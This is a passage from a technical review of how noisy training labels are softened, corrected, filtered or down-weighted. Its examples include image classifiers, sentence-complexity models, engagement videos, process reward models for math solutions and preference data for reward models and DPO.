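| Softened label | 61.84% | 62.72% | 61.07% | 62.15% |
| Set of labels | 62.70% | 63.06% | 60.34% | 62.00% |
| Negative label | 61.19% | 62.12% | 62.70% | 63.06% |

Sets of labels worked slightly better than ordinary label correction for mislabelled pictures, and deletion was worst in every case. But the new targets may not explain all of the gain over deletion. The gradient of the negative label equals the probability of the least likely class, which can't exceed 1/80, so the negative label should have almost the same direct effect as deletion, yet it scored about 2.8 points higher. The full method also trains the network to give similar features and predictions for altered copies of a picture. Deleted pictures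 probably drop out of this training too, so part of the benefit may come from keeping the picture, whatever its target.

Another of their tests supports this. With the 50% random errors, adding the flagged examples without the extra consistency training raised accuracy only from 56.11% to 56.75%. The full method, which includes that training, reached 62.90%.

### When the model's mistakes become its targets

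The main objection to all these methods except voting is that they use the model to judge its own training data. Suppose the difficult picture does show a cat, but the model predicts a dog. The method treats the disagreement as evidence against the label. With α_i = 0.8, the correct label loses four fifths of its weight, and if training also lowers the entropy, the step strengthens the wrong prediction. The next prediction may then be more confident, which raises α_i in a method like ProSelfLC. Researchers call this confirmation bias. It is most dangerous for rare classes, where few other examples can correct the mistake.

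Lu and colleagues varied α in bootstrapping and found that values of 0.6 to 0.7 worked best, far above the 0.05 that Reed and colleagues had suggested. Accuracy fell when α went above that range.

One option is a warm-up, which means training on the given labels for a while before trusting the model. Sun and colleagues do this for the first 10 of 200 epochs on CIFAR-100, and the time factor in ProSelfLC has a similar purpose. A warm-up relies on the model learning correct patterns first. It can't help if annotators usually give one kind of picture the same wrong label, because that error is also a simple pattern that the model can learn early. Timing can matter too. With 60% random errors, ProSelfLC reached 47.4% to 47.7% accuracy for values of B from 8 to 14, but only 32.3% with B = 16, which is worse than hard labels. Wang and colleagues used a fixed random seed, so the low result may have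 been one unlucky run.

Another approach is to take the predictions from a different model. Sun and colleagues update their averaged copy of the model at every step by keeping 99% of the copy's old weights and adding 1% of the model's new ones. The copy loses half of any earlier influence after 69 steps, and one pass through their training set takes about 390. It therefore smooths out brief fluctuations but soon reproduces any mistake that persists. Two separately trained networks that choose examples for each other protect better against this, though they can still make the same mistakes if they learn from the same wrong labels.

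It is also possible to keep the labels out of most of the network. Hsieh, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoREL*, deal with datasets that have both wrong labels and a few very large classes alongside many small ones. They first use contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels to give two altered copies of a picture similar features. A classifier then predicts each picture's class, and the method changes a label only if the prediction disagrees with it. The new target is

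q_i = (p + w y_i) / (1 + w)

which is label correction with α_i = 1/(1 + w). The weight w is the model's probability for the given label times a factor that is close to 1 for rare classes and falls towards 0 for very common ones. Finally, three classifiers train on the new targets, each suited to classes of a different size, while the feature network stays fixed.

If cats make up 10% of the training set, the rarity factor is 0.78, and the cat picture gets a target of about 0.17 for cat and 0.79 for dog. The labelled class gets a higher target when the model ranks it a close second. In the paper's example, the model gives the labelled class 0.3 and another class 0.4, and with w = 0.3 the labelled class gets the larger target, 0.46 against 0.31. The rarity factor hardly matters when there are many classes, since even a class with 5% of the data gets a factor of 0.94.

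Hsieh and colleagues tested the new targets on a version of CIFAR-100 whose largest class had 100 times as many pictures as its smallest.

| Stage | 40% changed to similar classes | 60% random |
|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 34.63% | 33.79% |
| Second stage, original labels | 33.41% | 23.68% |
| Second stage, corrected labels | 35.69% | 36.34% |

With random errors, correcting the labels raised second-stage accuracy by 12.7 points, but only 2.6 points of that were an improvement over the first classifier. The rest came from avoiding the damage of retraining on the bad labels. Contrastive learning made a much larger difference. With errors between similar classes, it raised accuracy from 17.89% to 34.43% before any label correction.

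A small set of trusted examples provides evidence that the model's mistakes can't contaminate. In *TrainRef*, Ma, Liu and colleagues argue that simply switching a label from one class to another improves accuracy but does less for reliable confidence, especially when there are many classes and therefore more ambiguous examples. They use a small reference set to give ambiguous examples a distribution over classes. Their code finds suspect labels with influence functions, which estimate how a single training example affects the model's predictions on others, and then fine-tunes the model on the corrected data. Other methods often need trusted labels too, though less visibly. For example, Wang and colleagues chose the settings for ProSelfLC using a trusted fifth of the training set, or 10,000 pictures for CIFAR-100.

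Trusted examples can also calibrate the scores. Chibane and colleagues found that calibrating a model before ranking examples stopped their filter from removing minority classes too quickly, and softening amounts are just as sensitive to calibration. Suppose held-out data show that the model in the cat example is overconfident and its logits should be halved. The corrected prediction is 0.22 for cat, 0.63 for dog and 0.15 for fox. The predicted class is still dog, but the highest α_i that ProSelfLC could assign falls from 0.53 to 0.17. Calibration corrects the model's confidence only on average, so a wrong prediction about a particular picture can still be trusted too much.

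### Should doubtful examples get more softening or less?

All the methods so far soften a label more when the model disagrees with it. SmoothOperator does the opposite, using the margin u from above:

α_i = 2α / [1 + exp(su)]

where α is the usual amount of label smoothing and s sets how strongly the margin matters. With α = 0.3 and s = 3, a clear example with a margin of −0.9 gets a softening amount of 0.56. The cat picture, with a margin of 0.75, gets only 0.06.

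This makes sense for the different goal that Bahavan and colleagues have, which is for a model to recognise when a picture belongs to a class it has never seen, such as a new species of bird. They train the network to place each known class in a compact cluster, so that unfamiliar pictures are more likely to fall outside. The label pulls each example towards the centre of its class, and softening weakens that pull. Clear examples are already near the centre and need little pull, while those close to another class need the most, provided their labels are right. If one of these is wrongly labelled "cat", the method pulls it towards the cat cluster almost as strongly as a hard label would.

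The margin can't show which case applies, because a hard example with a correct label and an easy one with a wrong label can have the same margin. The choice of direction therefore depends on prior knowledge of the dataset. Bahavan and colleagues used standard collections of bird, car and aircraft images and added no wrong labels.

Even there, which examples got more softening mattered less than the average amount. The performance score combines correct classification of known classes with rejection of unknown ones. Across 12 combinations of dataset and training method, SmoothOperator improved this score over fixed smoothing by an average of 0.62 points when the unknown classes were easy to tell apart from the known ones, and by 0.54 when they were similar. Giving every example in a batch the batch's average amount of softening kept 0.44 and 0.49 points of these gains. Reversing the order,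 so that the most doubtful examples got the most softening, kept 0.37 and 0.20. Much of the benefit seems to come from the average amount growing as the model becomes more confident. In one of the bird experiments, it rose from 0.3 to 0.52.

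## Which gives the better model in direct comparisons, softening or filtering?

A clean comparison would flag the doubtful examples once, then train one model with those examples deleted and another with their labels softened, leaving everything else unchanged. Few experiments come close to this. Sun and colleagues came close by swapping one treatment for the other within their own method, and softening beat deletion by 1.2 to 2.5 points. Most other studies combine softening with filtering or also change the training schedule, so their headline numbers can reflect more than the effect of softening.

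Methods have combined relabeling with filtering since at least 2019. SELFIE, which Song, Kim and Lee proposed that year, trains on low-loss images with their given labels, assigns a new hard label to images on which the model's predictions have stayed consistent, and skips the rest until its predictions on them become more consistent. A good result from such a method doesn't show whether relabeling or filtering produced it.

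### Easy and difficult sentences

*How Much Noise Can BERT Handle?* compares several ways of handling noisy labels on one task, deciding whether a sentence is too complex for a children's encyclopedia. The classifier is BERT, a fairly small language model. Every training sentence from Wikipedia is labeled "complex", and every one from Vikidia, an encyclopedia for children, is labeled "simple". Many of these labels are wrong because Wikipedia contains plenty of easy sentences.

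The study measures performance by AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen complex sentence a higher score than a randomly chosen simple one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The researchers cleaned the test sentences by hand.

| Treatment | English sentences flagged | English AUC | French sentences flagged | French AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.52 | – | 0.92 |
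| Filter based on clusters of similar sentences | 0.8% | 0.92 | 49% | 0.92 |
| Filter based on high loss | 6.8% | 0.83 | 19% | 0.92 |
| Filter using two networks | 43% | 0.78 | 33% | 0.54 |
| Label smoothing | 20% | 0.81 | 25% | 0.94 |

In the table, filtering appears to do better in English and smoothing in French, but the smoothing row doesn't test softening alone. In the study, each method first flags noisy sentences, and the final classifier then trains only on the others. The smoothing run therefore seems to have also deleted a fifth of the English sentences and a quarter of the French ones.

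The English baseline is also suspicious. The best filter removed only 3,037 of about 363,000 sentences, which seems too few to have held the AUC down to 0.52. More likely, the untreated classifier had collapsed into labeling almost every sentence complex, which is correct for 94% of the English training set. In that case, any change that prevented the collapse would look like a large success.

The French results are easier to interpret because the classifier worked without either treatment. Deleting almost half of the two million sentences left the AUC unchanged, so those sentences neither helped nor hurt much. Smoothing with its filter raised the AUC by two points.

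Tests on other languages were also inconclusive. The English classifier did better with smoothing than with the cluster filter on Catalan, Spanish, Italian and Russian sentences, but much worse on French ones. It averaged 0.780 with smoothing and 0.777 with the filter. The French classifier did better with the filter, scoring 0.806, compared with 0.795 with smoothing and 0.802 with neither.

The researchers also read 230 English and 237 French sentences that three different methods had all flagged. Only 46 of the English sentences and 62 of the French ones had the wrong label. Many of the others were broken fragments, leftover markup or lists of names. Deleting a string of category tags doesn't hurt the classifier, because neither "simple" nor "complex" describes it. But the researchers found nothing wrong with 92 of the English sentences (40%) and 78 of the French ones (33%), so removing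 every sentence that all three methods flagged would have discarded many good ones.

### Near misses in engagement labels

Some labels are doubtful because the boundaries between classes are unclear. Vedernikov, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Large Language Models Are Good Noise Handlers in Engagement Analysis*, study videos of people learning online. In EngageNet, their largest dataset, the labels run from 0 for "not engaged" to 3 for "highly engaged".

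To find doubtful labels, the researchers use a vision-language model, which answers 15 yes-or-no questions about each clip, such as whether the student often glances away from the screen, and then gives the clip its own rating. The clip keeps its hard label if the model's rating matches the human label. It also keeps the hard label if the two differ by two or three levels, because the researchers assume that such a large gap is the model's mistake.

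They soften a label only when the human and model ratings differ by one level, and they split the target between the two ratings. For example, if the human label is 2, the model's rating is 3, and the human label keeps a weight of 0.7, the target is (0, 0, 0.7, 0.3). This corresponds to α_i = 0.3 and an r that puts all its weight on the model's rating. They choose the actual weight by grid search.

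The classifier first trains on the clips with hard labels, and a second stage adds the near misses with softened labels. Vedernikov and colleagues compare this with ordinary training and with a one-stage version that seems to leave out the near misses. The table gives accuracy for EngageNet and F1 scores for the two smaller datasets, DREAMS and PAFE. The F1 score combines the share of a class's members that the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that class.

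| Dataset and type of input | Hard labels on all clips | One stage | Two stages, near misses softened |
|---|---|---|---|
| EngageNet, eye gaze | 64.33% | 59.29% | 64.61% |
| EngageNet, head pose and facial movement | 65.08% | 61.62% | 66.29% |
| EngageNet, eye gaze and facial movement | 65.17% | 61.44% | 65.73% |
| DREAMS, eye gaze | 0.357 | 0.317 | 0.423 |
| DREAMS, head pose | 0.185 | 0.301 | 0.405 |
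| PAFE, head pose | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

If the one-stage version does leave out the near misses, deleting them lowered accuracy on EngageNet by 3.5 to 5 points. Restoring them with softened labels recovered the loss and raised accuracy 0.3 to 1.2 points above ordinary training. Most of the benefit therefore came from keeping the clips, and the softened labels contributed at most a small part. The EngageNet validation set has 1,071 clips, so a gain of 0.28 points is three clips.

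Softening may account for even less of the improvement than that, because the full method also gives reliable clips more weight and splices their segments into new training clips, and no run added the near misses back with hard labels. The full method also did 0.1 to 0.75 points worse than ordinary training on three other types of EngageNet input that the comparison leaves out.

The DREAMS results look more favourable, since the two-stage version had the best score for all seven types of input. But ordinary training scored exactly 0.185 on four of them, which suggests the classifier gave nearly every clip the same label. PAFE has only two classes, so every disagreement with the vision-language model counts as a near miss, which would make the one-stage version a plain filter on disagreement.

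Disagreement between the vision-language model and the original label is a weak sign of a bad label. Ten experienced raters re-rated 50 EngageNet clips. They matched the original label 46% of the time and came within one level 89% of the time. They matched it 42% of the time on clips where the model had agreed with the label, and 50.5% of the time where the model had disagreed. A filter that kept only the clips where the model agreed would therefore have removed the clips whose labels people matched more often.

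### Keeping examples at a lower weight

Down-weighting keeps doubtful examples with their original hard labels, so comparing it with deletion shows how useful those examples are without softening. *LANE* (Sosea and Caragea, 2026) makes this comparison on ten text datasets, with classes such as emotions, news topics and star ratings.

LANE's quality score starts from the logit of the given label minus the highest logit among the other classes, which is negative when the model ranks another class higher. An older filter averages this difference over the training epochs and deletes the examples with the lowest averages. LANE makes a negative difference more negative the further the model's top class is in meaning from the given label. In the paper's example, two sentences have the label "fear" and a difference of −0.6. The score becomes −0.67 if the model's top class is "anger" and −1.15 if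 it is "trust".

LANE then looks at all the examples with a negative average score. Those above the mean of this group keep their full weight, as do all examples with positive scores. Below the mean, the weight is

w = exp[−(score − μ)² / (2σ²)]

where μ is the mean and σ measures the spread. An example one σ below the mean has a weight of 0.61, and the weight falls to 0.14 at two σ and 0.01 at three. The worst examples are therefore all but deleted, and the method differs from a filter mainly in how it treats the middle.

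The table shows the paper's results averaged over the ten datasets, some scored by accuracy and others by F1. The second row is the older filter. The third is an earlier method that keeps every example and weights each one using a related score.

| Treatment | Labels as collected | 20% of labels shuffled | 40% of labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4 | 42.2 | did not converge |
| Delete examples with low scores | 62.1 | 44.3 | 33.7 |
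| Weight examples by a related score | 62.6 | 44.1 | 34.4 |
| LANE | 64.9 | 46.3 | 38.4 |

Deletion made the models slightly worse when the only errors were the original annotators' errors. When few labels are wrong, a filter mostly deletes hard examples that are labeled correctly. Deletion helped by about two points at 20% noise, and at 40% it gave a usable model where ordinary training failed.

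The earlier weighting method scores almost the same as deletion, so keeping the examples can't explain LANE's lead. LANE also trains a second network and adds contrastive learning, which pulls examples of the same class together. Sosea and Caragea tested a version of LANE that computes its weights from the same averages as the filter. It beat deletion by 0.5 to 1.2 points on all four datasets with their original labels. With 20% of labels shuffled, it scored higher than deletion on two datasets but 1.2 and 2.4 points lower on the other two. Most of these differences are within the variation between runs, and the weighted version probably still benefited from contrastive learning.

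The results with shuffled labels are also hard to explain. On a dataset of conversations with 32 emotions, shuffling 20% of the labels cut the score without softening or filtering from 58.5 to 11.6. When the same share of labels was wrong but mostly swapped for similar emotions, the score was 50.3. Random errors usually do less harm when there are many classes, so something else may have gone wrong in the runs with shuffled labels.

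Other weighting methods also keep every example. *LiLAW* (Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues, 2025), for instance, controls its weighting with only three learned numbers. Deleting an example amounts to giving it a weight of zero, so it isn't surprising that deletion and down-weighting often produce similar results.

### How eight completions label a step

The most informative comparison comes from process reward models, which score each step of a written solution for correctness. Developers use them to choose among several answers from a language model or to locate errors in its reasoning. Researchers have trained these models on the same mathematical solutions with hard and soft labels, with and without a filter.

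Paying people to label every step is expensive, so many developers estimate the labels. They take a solution up to a given step and have a language model, the sampler, finish it eight times. The soft label is the share of completions that reach the known final answer. The hard label is 1 if at least one completion reaches it and 0 otherwise.

With 2 successes out of 8, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.25. In the earlier notation, this is softening with α_i = 0.75 and an r that puts all its probability on "incorrect". This kind of softening can reverse the hard label, whereas softening towards the uniform distribution can never lower a two-class target from 1 to below 0.5.

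Both labels depend on the sampler as well as the step. A strong sampler may correct a mistake and reach the right answer, which makes a wrong step look correct, while a weak sampler may fail after a good step. If each completion succeeds with probability s, the chance that at least one of eight succeeds is 1 − (1 − s)⁸.

| Chance that one completion succeeds | Chance that the hard label is 1 |
|---|---|
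| 2% | 15% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 25% | 90% |
| 50% | 99.6% |

If a step is correct but the problem is so hard that the sampler finishes it only 5% of the time, the hard label marks the step as wrong about two times in three. If the step is wrong but the sampler repairs it 10% of the time, the hard label marks it as correct more than half the time. The soft label has the same problem because it estimates s, which can be 0.1 for a good step in a hard problem or a bad step in an easy one.

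*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this goes wrong on ProcessBench, a collection of 3,400 solutions in which people have marked the first mistake, if there is one. Labels based on the eight completions put the first mistake in the wrong place for 56% of solutions when the sampler was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and for 52% when it was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen math model. Mistakes marked too early were concentrated on problems that the sampler rarely solved. For the Qwen model, those marked too late were concentrated on problems it nearly always solved.

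### Soft and hard labels before and after a filter

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, started with about 500,000 problems and six to eight solutions to each. They labelled each step using eight completions, then trained one model on the hard labels and another on the soft ones. For both models, they dropped every step after the first one with no successful completions.

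On ProcessBench, a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracies on faulty and correct solutions, so a model can't score well by approving everything. On school-level problems, the model trained on hard labels found the first mistake in 67.1% of faulty solutions and recognised 90.2% of correct ones, for an F1 of 77.0. On the hardest problems, the figures were 13.3% and 41.9%, for an F1 of 20.2.

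Averaged over four sets of problems, the model trained on hard labels and the one trained on soft labels both scored 40.2. A third model, trained on about 264,000 examples with human labels, scored 56.5. When each model was used to choose the best of eight answers, the hard-label model chose correctly 65.5% of the time and the soft-label model 64.4%, but taking the most common answer gave 66.2%.

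The researchers then added a filter. A much larger language model, with 72 billion parameters, judged every step of each solution. They kept a solution only if its judgments and the eight completions agreed on where the first mistake was. In a trial with 860,000 solutions, about 40% passed.

That trial also compares deletion with relabelling. Models trained on the original labels scored 40.1, and models trained on the judge's labels for the same solutions scored 46.5. Keeping only the solutions where the two labels agreed gave about the same result as using the judge's labels, with less than half the data. So it made little difference to the score whether the researchers used the judge's labels to replace the original ones or to choose which solutions to keep.

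For the main test, Zhang and colleagues labelled 3 million solutions, filtered them down to 1.5 million, and trained models with soft and hard labels on both sets. The two kinds of label again gave similar results before filtering. Filtering improved both kinds of model, but those trained on hard labels were then clearly better on ProcessBench and at choosing answers.

The researchers suggest that noise had hidden the difference. A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose 2 of 8 completions succeed for each step in a group of similar steps, and a share c of the steps are correct. A model that treats the steps alike should give them a score of c, but it learns a score of 1 from the hard labels and 0.25 from the soft ones.

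| Share of the steps that are correct | Error with hard labels | Error with soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (before filtering, say) | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 (after filtering, say) | 0.05 | 0.70 |

In general, a softened target q is closer to the right score than a hard label of 1 only if c is below (1 + q)/2, which is 0.625 for q = 0.25. A filter that removes most of the wrong labels raises c above this limit, and the soft labels are then too low for steps that are almost certainly correct.

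Another of their experiments fits this explanation. The researchers varied how many of the eight completions had to succeed before a step was labeled 1, meaning correct. Results got steadily worse as they raised this number, so steps with few successes must have been correct often enough to justify that label.

Zhang and colleagues add that eight completions give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If the true rate is 0.5, the standard error of the soft label is about 0.18. The hard label is much less sensitive to this sampling error, because the chance that all eight completions fail is only 0.4%.

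The comparison is flawed, however, because the models with hard labels used cross-entropy and those with soft labels used squared error. If the score comes from a logistic function, the gradient for squared error is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by 2p(1 − p), which is small when the model is confident. For a wrong step that the model scores at 0.95, the gradient is 0.95 with cross-entropy but only 0.09 with squared error. The two losses also differed before filtering, when the results were level, so the loss alone can't explain why filtering favoured hard labels. It may still have widened the gap, and a run with soft labels and cross-entropy would have been a fairer comparison.

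### Softening only the steps near the mistake

Ding and colleagues soften far fewer labels. Their method, SCAN, first measures how often the sampler solves each problem from the beginning in 64 or 128 attempts, and discards the problems it rarely solves. For the remaining problems, SCAN labels every step as correct if the solution's final answer is right, and runs eight completions per step only on solutions with a wrong answer.

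The method then finds the first step with no successes. All earlier steps get a hard label of 1, except the two just before it, which get a softened label:

q = min(c / b, 1)

Here c is the share of completions that succeed from that step, and b is the sampler's success rate on the whole problem. Dividing by b is meant to remove the effect of the sampler's ability. The method softens the labels of these two steps because a good sampler can often still recover for a while after a mistake, so the real mistake tends to come slightly before the point where every completion fails.

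Suppose the sampler solves a problem 80% of the time and a faulty solution has five steps.

| Step | Successful completions | Hard label | Soft label | SCAN's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 of 8 | 1 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 of 8 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 of 8 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 2 of 8 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sharp drop at step 4 suggests that the mistake is there and that the sampler corrected it twice. SCAN's label for that step accounts for the possible mistake, while the hard label trains the model to approve the step. Unlike ordinary soft labels, SCAN's labels also leave the first two steps at 1.

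Now suppose that 2 of 8 completions succeed on a problem that the sampler solves only a quarter of the time. The soft label is again 0.25 and the hard label is 1. SCAN's label is min(0.25/0.25, 1) = 1, because the sampler succeeds as often after this step as it does from the start, so there is no evidence that the step did harm. The rescaling keeps a correct step from getting a lower label just because the problem is hard. This case should seldom arise in practice, because the researchers class a 25% success rate as low confidence, and their selection tends to drop such problems.

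SCAN's main result is a rise in F1 on ProcessBench from 19.9 to 59.1. The lower figure is the score of the starting model, prompted to judge solutions before any training on step labels. The rise therefore measures the effect of the whole training set, not the difference between soft and hard labels. The trained model scored 56.8 with 101,000 examples, about the same as the model trained on human labels, and 59.1 with 197,000 examples from three samplers.

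The softening experiment varied how many steps before the estimated mistake got a softened label. Softening two steps worked better than softening all of them or none, and with none softened, the model overfit the wrong labels. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues that soft labels on every step are a poor choice, but it also shows that softening some labels can improve on hard labels even when the data has already been filtered.

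On ProcessBench, SCAN's selection procedure alone reduced the share of solutions whose first mistake was labeled in the wrong place from 56% to 19% for the Llama sampler and from 52% to 29% for the Qwen one. SCAN did not test deleting the two steps whose labels it softens, which might have worked just as well.

They did combine SCAN with a filter like that of Zhang and colleagues, this time using a judge with 32 billion parameters. With 100,000 examples, the filter alone gave an F1 of 52.5, and adding SCAN raised it to 60.8. Accuracy in choosing the best of eight answers rose from 69.0% to 70.3%. An outside judge and SCAN's treatment of the labels therefore seem to catch partly different errors.

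### Repairing the labels and then revising them

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from hard labels for about a million steps in 128,000 solutions. Hard labels of this kind matched human labels on 61% to 67% of steps, depending on the sampler.

The first treatment deals with repaired mistakes. A language model with 7 billion parameters checks whether each completion that reached the right answer did so by correcting the step in question. If so, the completion counts as a failure for that step. The method then recomputes the hard labels.

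The second treatment softens labels during training. After training a model on the repaired labels, Xie and colleagues compare its score for each step with the step's label. If the two differ by more than a threshold, the score becomes the new label. They do this three times, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. In the first round, a step with the label 1 and a score of 0.6 gets the label 0.6, while one with a score of 0.75 keeps the label 1. This is label correction with α_i equal to 0 or 1.

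| Training labels | F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|
| Original hard labels | 30.4 |
| After label repair | 44.3 |
| After repair and three rounds of revision | 57.4 |
| Filtered hard labels of Zhang and colleagues | 73.5 |

In one of the paper's examples, the first model gave a correct conversion between number bases a score of 40 out of 100, and the final model gave it 89. In another, the first model gave 89 to a step that wrongly treats 481 (13 × 37) as a prime number. That score dropped to 43 after the repair and to 36 after the revision.

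The gain of 13 points from revision is the strongest result for softening among these studies, but Xie and colleagues didn't compare revision with deleting the steps on which the model and the label disagreed. Each round added training as well as new targets, and they didn't report further rounds with unchanged labels, so the extra training may account for some of the gain.

The filtered model's much higher score doesn't show that filtering beats softening either. Both models have 7 billion parameters, but the filtered one trained on about 1.5 million examples and used a judge ten times its size. Xie and colleagues attribute the remaining gap largely to the amount of data, since their own scores were still rising as they added more. SCAN's result with a filter partly supports this, because its model reached only 60.8 with 100,000 examples, even though its judge was also much larger than 7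 billion parameters.

### Where softening won and where it lost

How well softening works depends less on the amount of noise than on whether the softened target is close to how often the label is right for that kind of example. The unfiltered step labels were very noisy, yet soft labels did no better than hard ones. The sampler's success rate is often a poor target because it falls on hard problems even when every step is correct. SCAN's softened labels are closer because the method adjusts for the problem's difficulty and changes only the steps where the mistake probably lies. In the engagement data, people matched the original label less than half the time but were usually within one level, so a target split between neighbouring levels also describes the evidence reasonably well.

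This also explains why softening can help before filtering but hurt after it. Filtering makes the remaining labels more reliable, so they need less softening, but Zhang and colleagues left their success rates unchanged. SCAN's labels still helped after filtering, perhaps because most of them were already hard.

Deletion did well when the filter had evidence that the labels didn't already contain and when plenty of data remained. The 72-billion-parameter judge read the steps themselves, and 1.5 million solutions remained after filtering. Deletion did badly on EngageNet, where the labels were checked against a model that matched the human label only about half the time. EngageNet has just under 8,000 training clips, and if near misses are as common in the training set as in the validation set, deleting them removes more than a quarter of the clips.

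## How are doubtful human preference labels softened when training language models?

A known final answer helps reveal wrong labels on the steps of a mathematical solution. Many qualities that developers want from a language model, such as tact or helpfulness, cannot be checked this way, so developers ask people to compare answers. Each comparison produces a preference pair, which is two answers to the same prompt and a label showing which one the annotator preferred.

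Annotators often disagree about these pairs. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and their crowd workers, and about 73% among annotators at OpenAI. If the OpenAI disagreement came entirely from independent random mistakes, each annotator would be wrong about 16% of the time.

### Scores, margins and DPO

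A reward model gives each answer a score. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the chosen answer:

p = 1 / [1 + exp(−m)]

Here m is the margin, the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one. A margin of 0 gives p = 0.5, a margin of 1 gives 0.73 and a margin of 2.2 gives 0.9. Training minimises −log p, which is the cross-entropy loss for two classes with a hard label on the chosen answer. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers with high scores.

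Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. It keeps the same loss but calculates the margin from the language model's own probabilities:

m = β × [log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))]

Here π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, π_ref is the probability assigned by a frozen copy from before this training, and β is a constant. Suppose training has tripled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × log 6, or 0.18, and p is only 0.54. Training on a hard label keeps pushing the two answers' probabilities apart however large the margin becomes, even if the annotator clicked the wrong answer.

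### Ten models vote on each pair

Wang and colleagues looked for bad labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of about 170,000 comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different random orders. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's and averaged the result across the ten models to get the "preference strength". It was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected answer higher even though they had been trained to prefer the other one.

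One prompt asked for a singer's home address. The chosen answer refused, the rejected one gave an address, and the preference strength was 9.16. Another prompt asked for help with a running routine. Both answers replied with almost the same question, and the preference strength was 0.0027.

To check the scores, the researchers had GPT-4 label the validation pairs, which they sorted by strength and split into groups of 500. The last column below shows the value of the noisy labels under the (1 − 2ρ)² rule, where ρ is the share of labels that are wrong, assuming GPT-4's choices are correct.

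| Group of 500 pairs | Original labels that match GPT-4 | Clean labels they are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 95.6% | 416 |
| Strength near zero | 54.4% | 4 |
| Weakest | 16.4% | 226, if reversed |

The rule also applies to labels known to be wrong more than half the time, provided the learner reverses them. By this measure, the weakest pairs contain more than fifty times as much information as the pairs near zero.

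Reward models trained separately on each tenth of the training data followed the same pattern. Models trained on the two weakest tenths did worse than guessing on the validation set, and those trained on the next two were about 50% accurate. The other six tenths produced clearly useful models, although the strongest tenth did not produce the best one. However, GPT-4 is an imperfect judge and may share biases with the reward models, such as favouring longer answers.

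### Reversing, softening and widening the margin

If GPT-4's judgments of the weakest group are correct, those labels are wrong 84% of the time, and the best target for the "chosen" answer is about 0.16. Softening towards the uniform distribution can only lower the target to 0.5, which trains the model to score the two answers equally and discards the information that the label is usually wrong. It is better to reverse the label, ideally with a target of 0.84 for the other answer.

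Wang and colleagues found that reversing the labels of the two weakest tenths improved the reward models trained on them. They also found that either reversing or softening the labels limited the harm on the weakest tenth.

Softening also helped on the strongest tenth of pairs, where nearly all the labels were probably right. With hard labels, the training loss quickly fell to almost zero, and the researchers think the model was learning superficial patterns. Soft labels kept the loss from reaching zero and clearly improved validation performance. But on pairs ranked between 30% and 40% from the bottom, soft labels had almost no effect. This is unsurprising, since the hard labels on such pairs conflict so often that their average target is already close to 0.5.

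Wang and colleagues also tried an adaptive margin, which subtracts the preference strength from the margin m before calculating the loss. The model then has to separate the answers further when the preference is strong. When the strength is negative, the subtraction effectively down-weights the pair. At m = 0, a hard label pushes the margin up with a force of 0.5, but a strength of −2 reduces this to 0.12. The adaptive margin helped slightly on the ambiguous pairs and more when they applied it to the whole dataset.

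The main comparison tested reversing the labels of doubtful pairs and softening them, with soft labels applied only where the preference strength was below zero. It did not test deleting the pairs. Reward models trained without either treatment scored higher on the original validation labels, but their results fluctuated on pairs that GPT-4 had relabelled. Reward models trained with reversed or softened labels were steadier and made the later reinforcement learning more stable. GPT-4 judged the resulting language models clearly better on harmful prompts, with a smaller gain on ordinary ones.

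### One error rate for every pair

Training ten reward models takes a lot of compute. A less demanding approach is to assume that every label has the same probability ε of being wrong. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, gives the chosen answer a target of 1 − ε and the rejected one a target of ε. This is label smoothing with α = 2ε, because uniform smoothing splits α evenly between the two answers.

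Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*, write the loss as (1 − ε) times the loss on the recorded label plus ε times the loss on the reversed one. Since log(1 − p) = log p − m, this simplifies to

loss = −log p + εm

as Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *GRAM*, where they use ε = 0.1 to train a reward model. The first term rewards a larger margin, but by less and less as the margin grows, while the second penalises it at a constant rate. The gradient with respect to m is p − (1 − ε), which is zero at a margin of log[(1 − ε)/ε]. With ε = 0.1, the best margin is log 9, or about 2.2. Beyond that, the pair starts to pull its two answers back together.

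Robust DPO (rDPO), which Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024, applies backward correction, the reverse of smoothing, to preference pairs. With ε = 0.1, the target for the chosen answer is 1.125 and the gradient is p − 1.125. The gradient is always negative, so no margin minimizes the loss on a single pair. Even when p is almost 1, each further unit of margin lowers the loss by about 0.125.

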